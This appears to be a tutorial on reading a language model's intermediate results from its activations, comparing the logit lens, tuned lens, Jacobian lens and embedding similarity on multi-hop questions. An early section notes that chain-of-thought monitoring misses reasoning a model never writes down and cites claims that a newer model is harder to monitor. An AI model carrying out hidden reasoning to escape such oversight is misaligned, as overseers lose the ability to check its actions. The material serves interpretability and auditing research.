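# Reading intermediate results from a language model's activations on the prompt with the logit lens and embedding similarity

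## What a model can work out before it writes anything

A large language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next fragment, picking one, appending it and repeating the process. Before it picks the first fragment, it has already processed the whole prompt, and this processing can complete part, and sometimes all, of the work needed to answer a question. Researchers have two fairly simple ways to look for the results inside the model. The logit lens decodes the model's internal vectors into words from its vocabulary. Embedding similarity compares the same vectors with the vectors of the values a researcher expects to find.

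The correct continuation of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" would be "Austin", and the obvious way to reach it is to first identify the state as Texas. Texas is an *intermediate result* because the answer requires it, but neither the prompt nor the answer states it. It is also a *bridge entity* because it links the two steps of the question. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses that term for Stevie Wonder in the prompt "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". Each fact that the answer depends on counts as one hop, so both prompts have two.

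A model can also write its steps down before it answers, as in "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin". This written reasoning is called a *chain of thought*, while a bare "Austin" is a *direct answer*. The difference matters for safety because companies read the chain of thought to check that an AI agent is not taking unauthorised actions (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms*, 2026). This check misses any step the model doesn't write down. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which it released that September, OpenAI conceded that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and stressed the need for auditing techniques that go beyond the written reasoning.

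### From the prompt to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each of the eight words in the Dallas prompt is one token. The model replaces each token with its *input embedding*, a long list of numbers learned in training that is the same wherever the token occurs.

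From then on the model keeps one running vector per token, the *residual stream*, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Every layer reads the vectors, computes something from them and adds the result. An *activation* is the vector that the model holds for one token after one layer. Two kinds of machinery do the adding, as Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, describe: multi-layer perceptrons process information within a single position, and attention moves information between positions. Write h(ℓ, t) for the activation after layer ℓ at the token in position t. In the common design,

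h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + A(ℓ, t) + M(ℓ, t)

where the attention term A(ℓ, t) draws on the previous layer's activations at positions 1 to t, and the perceptron term M(ℓ, t) draws only on what position t now holds.

After the last layer, L, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the *unembedding*, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for each token. It then gives a token v with score s(v) the probability exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)), where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Above the final word "is", Austin should get the highest probability. The model also computes scores above the other tokens (above "capital" they probably favour "of"), but the prompt already supplies the next words there, so the model doesn't use these predictions.

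The two ends of the process are therefore easy to interpret and the middle is not. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, a first-layer activation holds hardly any information beyond which token stands at that position, while at the last layer one multiplication by the unembedding gives the next-token prediction. The layers between do the computing. It helps to lay the whole thing out as a grid, with the prompt running from left to right and the layers from bottom to top:

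| | The | capital | of | the | state | containing | Dallas | is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer L | h(L,1) | h(L,2) | h(L,3) | h(L,4) | h(L,5) | h(L,6) | h(L,7) | h(L,8) → next token |
| ⋮ | ⋮ | ⋮ | ⋮ | ⋮ | ⋮ | ⋮ | ⋮ | ⋮ |
| Layer 2 | h(2,1) | h(2,2) | h(2,3) | h(2,4) | h(2,5) | h(2,6) | h(2,7) | h(2,8) |
| Layer 1 | h(1,1) | h(1,2) | h(1,3) | h(1,4) | h(1,5) | h(1,6) | h(1,7) | h(1,8) |
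| Input embedding | h(0,1) | h(0,2) | h(0,3) | h(0,4) | h(0,5) | h(0,6) | h(0,7) | h(0,8) |

A *cell* is one layer at one token position, where a researcher takes a reading. Qwen3-235B, an open model with 94 layers, has 752 cells above the input embeddings for this short prompt.

The formula implies that information in the grid moves only straight up or up and to the right. An input embedding depends only on its own token. If one layer's activations up to position t depend only on tokens up to t, then so does everything the next layer adds at position t, and therefore the same is true at every layer. The cells above "state" can't reflect that the city is Dallas, because "Dallas" comes two words later. The earliest column in which the model could have derived Texas is the one above "Dallas".

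For the same reason, whatever a reading finds above the prompt's tokens was there before the model wrote a word. Later text cannot reach back and alter it, even if the model goes on to produce pages of reasoning. (If the prompt itself contains worked reasoning, say from an earlier turn of a conversation, that reasoning counts as input like anything else.)

The order of the layers also limits what a model can work out before it writes anything. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) point out in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that a model has to make two dependent lookups in the right order. If the layers that retrieve "Dallas is in Texas" come after the layers that retrieve "the capital of Texas is Austin", the model retrieves Texas too late to use it in the second lookup. A chain of thought removes this problem because the model writes "Texas" and then processes it from the first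 layer, like any other token.

Some recent models may loosen this limit. The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, running some layers more than once. According to Fortune, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues responded that the company had limited how much recurrence it used. When a model repeats layers, its grid has more rows than the model has distinct layers. The layers that retrieve facts can then use a value that formed late in the previous pass, though information still cannot move from later tokens to earlier ones.

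### Readable, computed, used

Suppose a method returns "Texas" from a middle layer at the "Dallas" token. Showing that the model worked out the state and then used it to look up the capital requires separate evidence for three claims. A value is *readable* if some method can decode it from an activation. The model *computed* the value if it derived it rather than copying it from the input. The model *uses* the value if the output depends on it.

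A common test of readability is the *linear probe*, a linear classifier trained on activations with known labels. For each candidate value it learns a direction w and an offset b, computes w·h + b for an activation h, and picks the candidate with the highest score. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-235B while it counted the variables in code snippets. They placed filler tokens, contentless text that was the same for every question, between the question and the answer. From layer 15 on, the probe predicted the correct count better from the activations above one kind of filler, a list of animal names, than it could without filler. The researchers add that the model may not use what the probe decodes.

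Another weakness of probes is that a probe trained on enough examples labelled "Texas" can itself learn to associate the vector for Dallas with that label. It will then output "Texas" whether or not the model derived the state.

Problems that don't rely on facts give a clearer case of a computed value. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, gave models small systems of equations. In one, ab is 51, da is 2ab − 21, and the model must find 3da − 79. The value of da is 81. That number appears nowhere in the equations, and the model can't recall it from training because the letters are arbitrary. If such values appear in the activations consistently across many problems, the model has computed them.

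Showing that the model uses an intermediate result requires an intervention. In *activation patching*, a researcher replaces an activation with one from another prompt and observes how the output changes. For the Dallas prompt, they could run the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", save the activation above the city name at some layer, and put it into the same cell of the Dallas run. If the answer changes from Austin to Sacramento, the output depends on something in that cell, but it can still be unclear what, because the patch replaces the entire vector. For example, a patch at the bottom of the grid amounts to editing the prompt, so the answer changes even though nothing there represents the city's state yet.

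Baherwani and colleagues copied activations from runs with the animal-name filler into runs with Fibonacci numbers as filler, which helped the model less. Copying the activations at layers 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the difference in performance, while copying those at layer 70 and above made performance worse. They caution that the early activations may steer the later computation without containing the useful values.

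A model can also fail in the opposite way, by forming the right intermediate value and then not using it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) draws on earlier mechanistic studies in which models correctly retrieved the bridge entity at the first hop, but the higher layers often did not use it. Even if "Texas" can be read from such a model's activations, the model may not answer "Austin".

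### The evidence from answers alone

A model's answers can show that it computes intermediate results, even without examining its activations. The test is whether it can correctly answer questions that need several steps without writing the steps out, once we have ruled out that it remembered or guessed the answers.

Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested this with chains of facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" Three open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) answered with their reasoning switched off. For the test of memory, a chain counted only if the model could answer each of its single facts, so a missing fact could not explain a failure. Detkov and colleagues also removed chains with a shortcut, meaning those where two non-neighbouring entities had a direct link in Wikidata or where an entity appeared in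 the name of an earlier one. The models answered 37–64% of the two-hop questions correctly, at most 12% of those with four or more hops, and 2–6% of those with six.

The models did better when the prompt supplied the facts. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name so that the models couldn't rely on memory. They also added sixteen decoy chains with the same relations, so guessing among the seventeen endpoints would succeed about 6% of the time. All three models solved every two-hop chain and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. At six hops, only Kimi was still above chance, at 29%. It thus seems much harder for these models to recall a fact and use it to recall another than to follow links given in the prompt.

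Even when the prompt contains everything a model needs, its accuracy depends heavily on the form of the question. The same team gave 15 open models random graphs of 50 to 60 nodes as lists of edges. The three models above could name a neighbour of a given node 99–100% of the time, but a node exactly two hops away only 9–40% of the time. The lower end of that range is no evidence of reasoning, because with about three neighbours per node, roughly one node in seven is two hops away, and a random pick would do as well.

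Even with the Wikidata filter, some web page may state the composed answer outright. Balesni and colleagues ruled this out by inventing the facts. They trained four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on fictional marriages and birthplaces, then asked in which city a character's spouse was born. The models recalled the individual facts and could combine them in a chain of thought, but their direct answers were no better than chance. Models did better when only one of the two facts was invented. For example, after learning that a fictional person named Kevin has Python as his favourite programming language, a model could often say directly who created Kevin's favourite programming language. No text from its original training can have stated the answer to that question. This is strong evidence that models can do two-hop reasoning without writing out the intermediate step. It also suggests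 that the chance-level result came from how the models acquired the facts, as Balesni and colleagues suspect.

Larger commercial models can work out more before answering. Brauer and colleagues cite a test by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 18% of three-hop questions right when answering directly and 34% with 300 counting tokens as filler before the answer.

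*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports the most extensive figures on what GPT-6 Astra can do without chain of thought ("no-CoT"). On a lookup task with chains of up to ten hops, Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 answered 63% correctly. On competition mathematics, Astra scored 77% and GPT-5.5 scored 39%. The testers also checked for hidden reasoning tokens and found none in about 71,000 samples from their filler experiments. The suite classes the lookup task as abstract reasoning, so the perfect score is probably better evidence that Astra can follow links than that it can chain remembered facts. Astra did worse on number puzzles, solving 31% of the sudoku and 15% of the kenken.

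The testers also expressed the ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. A plain fit gave 150 minutes. Because Astra had nearly reached the maximum score on ten of the benchmarks, they added ten imaginary ones with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed it would score zero on each. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a stated range of 8 minutes to an hour. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes. One commenter objected that Astra might well solve half of any new tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, which would make the assumed zeros too pessimistic. The objection seems fair, and the raw scores are safer evidence. The fits correct for guessing, but a high score on a public test such as GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, doesn't rule out that the model saw the questions in training.

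Accuracy also does not show how a model reached its answer. A model that answers "Austin" may have gone from Dallas to Texas to Austin, or it may have learned a direct association between two cities that often occur in the same texts. If the answer is wrong, the model may have missed the state, found the state but missed the capital, or found both in the wrong order of layers. A score of 50% on two-hop questions could come from any mixture of these cases, so it does not show which values the model formed or in which cells.

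*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) directly traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, answers the Dallas question. It described the model's internal mechanisms in terms of features, which are components of the model's activity that stand for particular concepts. According to a review of the paper, features for Dallas became active, then features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin.

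## How the logit lens and its corrected versions turn activations into words

To find features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, researchers first had to train additional models to interpret it. The logit lens needs only two parts that a transformer already has, its final normalisation and its unembedding. It goes back to a 2020 blog post by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*, which reported that the step GPT-2 uses to turn its last activation into a prediction also gives sensible words when applied to activations from the middle of the model. The formula is

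lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here h is the activation h(ℓ, t) from any layer ℓ and position t. The function norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard length and then multiplies each component by a learned weight. The unembedding W_U produces scores called *logits*, which give the method its name, and *softmax* converts these scores into probabilities. In the GPT-2 model that nostalgebraist mainly used, h has 1,600 components and W_U has 50,257 rows.

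At the last layer, the result is the model's next-token prediction. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains the result at an earlier layer to non-experts as the prediction the model would make if it had to produce its output at that point. Some accounts, including the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), leave norm out of the formula. Rescaling a vector changes how far apart the words' probabilities are but not their order. However, norm's learned weights can change the order, so it is safer to include norm.

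### Why it works at all

Because every layer adds to the vector it receives, the last activation at a position is the sum of any earlier one and everything the model has added since:

h(L, t) = h(ℓ, t) + Σ [A(j, t) + M(j, t)], with j running from ℓ+1 to L

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) points out that the logit lens sets this sum to zero. If we ignore the normalisation, the final score of "Texas" is the dot product of h(L, t) with the unembedding's row for "Texas". A dot product with a sum is a sum of dot products, so whatever an early layer adds along that row still counts towards the final score unless a later layer cancels it. In this sense, the earlier vectors are already partly in the output's format.

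As nostalgebraist notes, a model could rotate its vectors arbitrarily at each layer and still make exactly the same predictions, but the logit lens would then return nonsense from the middle layers. This is unlikely, partly because a layer that only adds to its input keeps the old format by default, so the model would have to learn a rotation. Training also usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones.

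In GPT-2, the lens's top word was typically nonsense in the earliest layers, then a word of roughly the right kind, then a good guess. For example, after "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top guess was "oreceptor" before it became the correct "oregressive". The probabilities were often close to the final ones well before the last layer.

Researchers usually present the results as a heatmap of layers by tokens, with the top word and one number in each cell. The heatmap can show words that the model never writes. In a workshop that Lincroft and colleagues ran before building their tool, a philosophy student gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked high in several layers, but the top result in the final layer was "co", presumably the start of "copilot".

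The kind of word that appears depends on the model. In GPT-2, the early layers almost never returned the input word at their position. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, Belrose and colleagues found that the top word was often the input word in more than half of the layers, so a researcher who sees "Dallas" at the position of "Dallas" in these models learns very little.

### A three-word example

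Suppose the vocabulary contains only Dallas, Texas and Austin, and we apply the lens at the last word of "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The table gives invented logits at three layers, each followed by its softmax probability.

| Layer | Dallas | Texas | Austin | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2.0 → 0.67 | 1.0 → 0.24 | 0.0 → 0.09 | Dallas |
| Middle | 0.5 → 0.14 | 2.0 → 0.63 | 1.0 → 0.23 | Texas |
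| Late | 0.0 → 0.02 | 2.0 → 0.18 | 3.5 → 0.80 | Austin |

For the early layer, exp(2.0) is 7.39, exp(1.0) is 2.72 and exp(0.0) is 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by this total gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The other rows are computed the same way.

The top word changes from the city to the state to the capital, as we would expect if the model solved the question in two hops. But the logit of Texas is 2.0 at both the middle and late layers. Its probability falls from 0.63 to 0.18 only because Austin's logit has risen above it. So a word's probability can drop without the model removing anything from the vector.

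### Scoring a detection

Whether Texas counts as found in this example depends on the scoring rule. The strictest common rule requires it to be the top word. Looser rules accept any place in the top k or any probability above a threshold. One can also record the rank itself, which is more informative in a real vocabulary, where second place and forty-thousandth place would both fail the top-word rule.

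Another option is to compare only words of the right kind. For an arithmetic problem, this means ignoring every token that is not a number. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* did this in a test where Claude had to silently count the characters in each line of a text. The score depended on the highest-ranked number, even if other words ranked above it. For the Dallas question, we could compare only the names of states. Suppose we add a fourth word, California, with logits 1.3, 0.2 and 0.5 at the three layers. A softmax over only Texas and California then gives Texas probabilities of 0.43, 0.86 and 0.82.

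| Does the rule detect Texas? | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word of the original three | no | yes | no |
| Top two of the original three | yes | yes | yes |
| Probability of at least 0.2 among the original three | yes | yes | no |
| Top word among the two states | no | yes | yes |

Only the middle layer passes under every rule. Restricting the candidates to states recovers Texas at the late layer, where Austin otherwise ranks above it. But this also guarantees that some state comes first in every cell, even if the model never computed the required state.

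Researchers often count a detection if the word turns up in any one of many cells, which makes chance hits more likely. For a 40-token prompt and a model with 34 layers, the whole grid has 1,360 cells, and if the top five words in each cell count, the word has 6,800 places in which to appear. A detection rate therefore means little until we know how often a wrong value would be detected under the same rule.

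The wrong value should be of the same kind as the right one. In the example, California scores higher than Texas at the early layer, so Texas ranking second among the original three words at that layer doesn't show that the model has identified the state. The word "state" in the prompt could have raised the scores of all state names, which comparing Texas with "banana" would not have revealed. Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) used this type of control in *MicroLens* when they applied lenses to two-hop questions. Their wrong value was a state that was the correct intermediate result for a different question. In another test, with several wrong answers available, they scored the one that the lens ranked highest, which makes the comparison as strict as possible.

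Tokens being compared should match in more than kind. A logit is a dot product with a token's row of the unembedding, so a token whose row has a larger norm tends to get more extreme logits and will enter top-k lists more often. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), a public review that Anthropic commissioned, suggests that this could favour English words over their translations. Belrose and colleagues measured a similar bias directly. They averaged each word's probability over a large body of text, once for the logit lens and once for the model's real output, and compared the two averages using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. For comparison, the real outputs of two Pythia models, one roughly 75 times the size of the other, differed by 0.0068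 bits. Some words therefore appear in the logit lens far more than they should, whatever the text is about.

### Different coordinates and the tuned lens

The main fault of the logit lens is that it decodes middle layers as if they represented words the same way the last layer does. Suppose activations had only two components, and the unembedding's row for Texas was (1, 0). If a middle layer stored Texas as (0, 1) and a later layer converted it to (1, 0), the logit lens would compute 1×0 + 0×1 = 0 at the middle layer and miss it. Swapping the two components first would give 1. The corrected lenses use a matrix to make this kind of conversion before applying the unembedding.

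There is good evidence of such a mismatch. Belrose and colleagues looked at how the components of the activations vary together in Pythia 12B. This pattern differed more between layers that were further apart, and it often changed sharply at the last layer. They also note that the later layers may add much the same vector to every token. The model can come to rely on this vector, but the logit lens leaves it out. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave nothing interpretable before layer 21, even in an extended version that kept the model's final layer.

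Their *tuned lens* corrects for both problems by learning a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer ℓ:

tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h + b_ℓ))

The matrix A changes the coordinates, and the vector b approximates what the later layers add on average. Training starts from the plain logit lens, with A as the identity matrix and b as zero, and adjusts both to minimise the average of Σ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)), where p is the model's output distribution and q is the lens's. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of about 260,000 tokens each. Because the target is the model's own output and not the correct answer, training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model lacks. The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens in every family of models they tested, and was much less biased.

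This training target is questionable for finding intermediate results, though. If the model's final output will be "Austin", training rewards the tuned lens for returning "Austin" as early as possible and penalises it for returning "Texas", the intermediate result.

### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers proposed a different correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Instead of training a matrix to predict the output, they measured how a small change to an activation affects the vectors at the end of the model. For a single prompt, the derivatives ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) form a matrix called the Jacobian. Its entry in row i and column j tells us how much component i of the final vector at position t′ changes per unit of change in component j of the activation at position t. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, uses the average of these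 matrices:

J_ℓ = E[ ∂h(L, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) ], averaged over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

J-lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this reduces to the logit lens. The average includes later positions, t′ > t, because attention can carry information from one token to later ones. It covers many prompts because a single Jacobian mixes a direction's general effect on the model's output with its effect in that particular text.

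To estimate J_ℓ for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers ran the model on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from text similar to its training data and saved the activations. For each component of the final vector, they summed that component over all positions and used backpropagation to compute the derivative of the sum with respect to every earlier activation. Each backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian for all layers and positions. Finally, they averaged the Jacobians over positions and then over sequences.

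Summing over all target positions gives the same result as summing over only t′ ≥ t, as the formula does, because an activation cannot affect earlier tokens and those derivatives are zero. The sum differs from the formula's average only by a constant factor, which the normalisation removes. The researchers took the derivatives of the second-to-last layer's vectors because including the last layer sometimes made the results noisier.

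Building a J-lens for a model with 2,560-dimensional vectors takes 2,560 backward passes per prompt, but only a few prompts are needed. In the Anthropic team's tests, a J-lens built from ten prompts did better than both other lenses. For *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer's group built one for Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 prompts, and one for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model from four prompts in about an hour on eight GPUs.

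### Regression or derivative?

Both corrected lenses put a matrix between the activation and the unembedding, but the matrix comes from training in one and from derivatives in the other. The review argues that a trained map predicts what the model will probably output from a state like the current one, including anything later layers usually compute from that state. A derivative measures what the model would become more likely to say if one component of the state were very slightly stronger. That change is too small to set off much new computation, so the result should stay closer to what the activation holds now.

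A simplified case shows how the trained map and the Jacobian differ. Let x be the amount of "Texas" in a middle activation, and suppose that x is either 0 or 1 in all the text we have. The later layers pass Texas on unchanged and add one unit of "Austin" only if x is above 0.5. In the data, Austin appears at the end exactly when Texas was present in the middle, so a straight line fitted to Austin against x has a slope of 1, and the trained map turns Texas into Texas plus Austin. The derivative of Austin with respect to x is zero at both x = 0 and x = 1, because a tiny change from either value doesn't cross the threshold. The derivative of Texas is 1, so the Jacobian returns only Texas, even though the later layers compute Austin from it.

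This argument is limited because real layers don't have such clean thresholds. If a later layer produced Austin in proportion to the amount of Texas, the derivative would capture that too. Zahedi and colleagues describe the J-lens direction for a word as whatever the later layers usually turn into that word, which is different from a list of what the activation contains. The J-lens is probably less contaminated by later computation than the tuned lens, but experiments are needed to determine how much less.

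### How the lenses compare in practice

The Anthropic team compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt had a known intermediate result, a single token that appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. The team chose one position per prompt and counted the result as found if it was among the lens's top k words at that position in any layer. To avoid depending on one value of k, they computed the share of results found for a range of values and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranked the right word first would score 1.

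The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-hop facts and word associations, and larger for multilingual prompts, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typos. The tuned lens came last overall, and for associations and poetry it found almost nothing. In those two sets, the researchers read the activations at a position where the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token would tend to return that token.

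One multi-hop prompt involved the planet Mars and had the answer "red". From earlier to later layers, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but returned fragments such as "valea" before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards, with "Mars" only at lower ranks. The researchers picked this prompt to illustrate the other lenses' faults, so the scores on the full sets are better evidence.

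When they instead measured how well each lens predicted the model's actual next token, the order was nearly reversed. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the J-lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the model. This fits the argument about regression: the lens that best anticipates the output is the one that most often hides the steps towards it. (A survey that reported only predictive accuracy would recommend the wrong tool for this job.)

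The comparison also showed that the tuned lens's matrix had almost no effect in the first third of Sonnet 4.5. Nearly all of the tuned lens's difference from the logit lens there came from the vector b, which is the same for every input. At those depths, the tuned lens predicts better because it has learned which words the model tends to output in general, not because it extracts more from the activation.

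It is less clear why the J-lens beats the logit lens. The natural explanation is that it corrects the coordinates, but it could also be that it counts effects on all later tokens, whereas the logit lens concerns only the next one. The Anthropic team tested one version of the J-lens restricted to the effect on the same position and another restricted to strictly later positions, and they describe the results as fairly consistent across their design choices. The review interprets the same results differently, concluding that most of the advantage comes from the later tokens because the versions limited to a single position only mildly outperformed the logit lens.

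The review's explanation uses the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model seems to look up many facts about him, including basketball. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan", so the logit lens is unlikely to return it. The J-lens also accounts for words that are likely a little later, as "basketball" is. If this explanation is right, the lenses differ largely in that the logit lens returns what a cell would make the model say next, while the J-lens returns what it would make the model say at some point. An intermediate result above a word in the middle of the prompt, such as "Texas" above "Dallas", is usually of the second type. Correcting the coordinates may still matter in earlier layers, where the Anthropic team reports that even the single-position version looked better than the logit lens on inspection.

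The evidence for the J-lens's lead comes mostly from Claude models and from the team that invented it. On Qwen 3.6 27B, the reviewer's group reproduced the results for multilingual prompts and typos, but not those for poetry and arithmetic. They had to write new test prompts, and they say their own errors or the weaker model could explain the failures.

### Two directions for the same word

We can also compare the lenses without scoring any detections, by comparing the directions they assign to a word in activation space. Up to the normalisation, the J-lens logit of Texas is the dot product of u, the word's row in the unembedding, with J_ℓ h. This equals the dot product of J_ℓᵀu with h, where J_ℓᵀ is the transpose of J_ℓ. The J-lens direction for a word is therefore J_ℓᵀu, which changes with the layer, while the logit lens uses u at every layer. A cosine of 1 between the two directions would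 mean that the lenses measure the same thing, and a cosine of 0 would mean that the directions are perpendicular.

Zahedi and colleagues computed these cosines for 203 words in Gemma-3-4B-it, a Google model with 34 layers. The average was 0.06 at layer 8, 0.31 at layer 20, 0.51 at layer 27 and 0.79 at layer 33. Two random directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so at layer 8 the lenses' directions for the same word are almost unrelated. The Anthropic team found that the average also rose in Sonnet 4.5, but earlier, from near zero to about 0.7 between roughly 38% and 58% of the model's depth. Gemma's average was still 0.31 at layer 20, which is 59% of the way through the model. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the Anthropic team averaged over the whole vocabulary.

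To find out what the directions stand for, Zahedi and colleagues edited the activations. They first added the direction of a chosen word to the activation at the last token of the prompt. With the logit-lens direction, the model output that word in at least 90% of cases from layers 6–8 onwards, depending on the task. With the J-lens direction, it reached that rate only from layers 22–30. They then tried to change what the model was reasoning about. In a prompt asking for the capital of France, for example, they replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "Japan" at the "France" token. At layer 20, the model gave the new country's capital for 73% of pairs with J-lens directions and 2% with logit-lens directions. For companies and their products, the figures at layer 21 were 45% with J-lens directions and 16% with logit-lens directions. Neither kind of direction worked for antonyms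 or translations, where the J-lens often fails to return a word even at that word's own position.

The first of these experiments suggests that the logit lens is useful for interventions, at least when the aim is to set the next word, although Barez and colleagues write that it is mainly a tool for decoding and offers little for interventions. The logit-lens direction acts like a word the model is about to output, while the J-lens direction acts more like a concept the model can use at later tokens. This may be why, on two-hop questions, the J-lens returns the unnamed state or country several layers earlier than the logit lens.

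## Comparing activations with the embeddings of expected values

A lens returns the highest-scoring words, and the researcher looks for the intermediate result among them. A researcher who knows in advance what values the steps of a problem produce can instead measure how similar each activation is to each value's embedding.

### The procedure

In one of Brauer and colleagues' systems of equations, ab is 51, da is 2ab − 21, and the model must find 3da − 79. To look for the intermediate results, a researcher would:

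1. List the values that the steps require, which are 102 (twice 51), 81 (102 minus 21) and 243 (three times 81). The answer is 164.
2. Look up the embedding e of each value, assuming for now that each value is a single token.
3. Run the prompt and save the activation h from every cell.
4. For every value and cell, compute either the dot product h·e or the cosine, h·e / (|h| |e|), where |h| is the length of h.
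5. Do the same for wrong values of the same kind and check whether the right values score higher.

A suitable wrong value to compare with 81 is 71, which da would equal if ab were 46. Both are two-digit numbers that the same formula could have produced, and neither appears in the prompt. The cosine is usually better than the dot product for comparing layers, because activations tend to get longer with depth, which makes their dot products larger.

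### How it relates to the logit lens

A logit is already a dot product, between the normalised activation and a row of the unembedding. In many current models, the normalisation divides h by |h|/√d, where d is the number of components, and then multiplies each component by a learned weight. If all those weights were 1, the logit of a token v with unembedding row u would be

logit(v) = √d × |u| × cos(h, u)

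So the logit lens multiplies a cosine by the length of the row and a constant. The learned weights aren't all 1, but multiplying the row by them gives the same logit as multiplying the activation, so the formula still holds if u is the reweighted row. Embedding similarity can therefore differ from the logit lens by leaving out the learned weights, ignoring the length of the row, or using input embeddings instead of unembedding rows.

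Row length alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose h is (3, 1) and two candidates have the rows (2, 0) and (0.9, 0.3).

| Row | Dot product with h | Length of row | Cosine with h |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 3×2 + 1×0 = 6 | 2 | 6 / (3.16 × 2) = 0.95 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 3×0.9 + 1×0.3 = 3 | 0.95 | 3 / (3.16 × 0.95) = 1.00 |

The dot product is higher for (2, 0) because that row is long, while the cosine is higher for (0.9, 0.3), which points in exactly the same direction as h. Dividing by the length of h, 3.16, scales both candidates' scores equally, so it can't change their order within a cell. The dot product is appropriate for finding which token the model would output, because the model uses it to compute its output. The cosine is better for checking whether an activation points towards a value, since it removes the advantage of tokens with long rows.

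The logit lens also applies a softmax, which makes each word's probability depend on all the others. *content based privilege transformer residual streams* notes that which token ranks first depends on the activation's angles to many unembedding rows, not on its projection onto any single row. A value can therefore have a fairly high cosine in a cell where the lens returns a different word. In the invented Dallas example, the dot product for Texas would have been as high at the late layer as at the middle one.

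### Overlap is not content

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) set out the general idea behind such comparisons in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*. Multiplying a vector by the embedding matrix gives one number per vocabulary item, and they argue that one can interpret the model's weights in this space as well as its activations. They mostly studied the weights of GPT-2 medium and left out the normalisation.

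An activation can have a high dot product with a word's direction even if it doesn't contain that word, because embeddings overlap. Zahedi and colleagues describe this dot product as how much of the word a cell holds. That would be exact if the embeddings were all perpendicular, but they can't be, since GPT-2 medium has 50,257 of them in a space of 1,024 dimensions. If the embedding of "Texas" is (1, 0) and that of "Houston" is (0.8, 0.6), an activation that contains only "Houston" scores 0.8 for "Texas". Words with related meanings often have similar embeddings, so "Dallas" may well resemble "Texas" before the first layer has computed anything.

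### Input or output embeddings

GPT-2 and Gemma have *tied* embeddings, meaning that they use one matrix both to turn tokens into vectors (the input embedding) and to score the next token (the unembedding). Llama and Mistral have *untied* embeddings, so training can make the two matrices different, and the researcher must choose which one to compare activations with. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), who present *InTraVisTo*, a tool for visualising activations, say that the earlier layers of untied models are easier to interpret with the input embedding, and the later layers with the unembedding.

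This makes sense because each vector starts out as an input embedding and ends where the unembedding scores it, and the layers in between change it step by step. Brunello and colleagues' tool therefore offers a weighted average of the two matrices, in which layer ℓ of L uses

W(ℓ) = (1 − ℓ/L) × W_in + (ℓ/L) × W_out

At layer 8 of 32, for example, the input embeddings would have a weight of 0.75. The formula is linear only for convenience.

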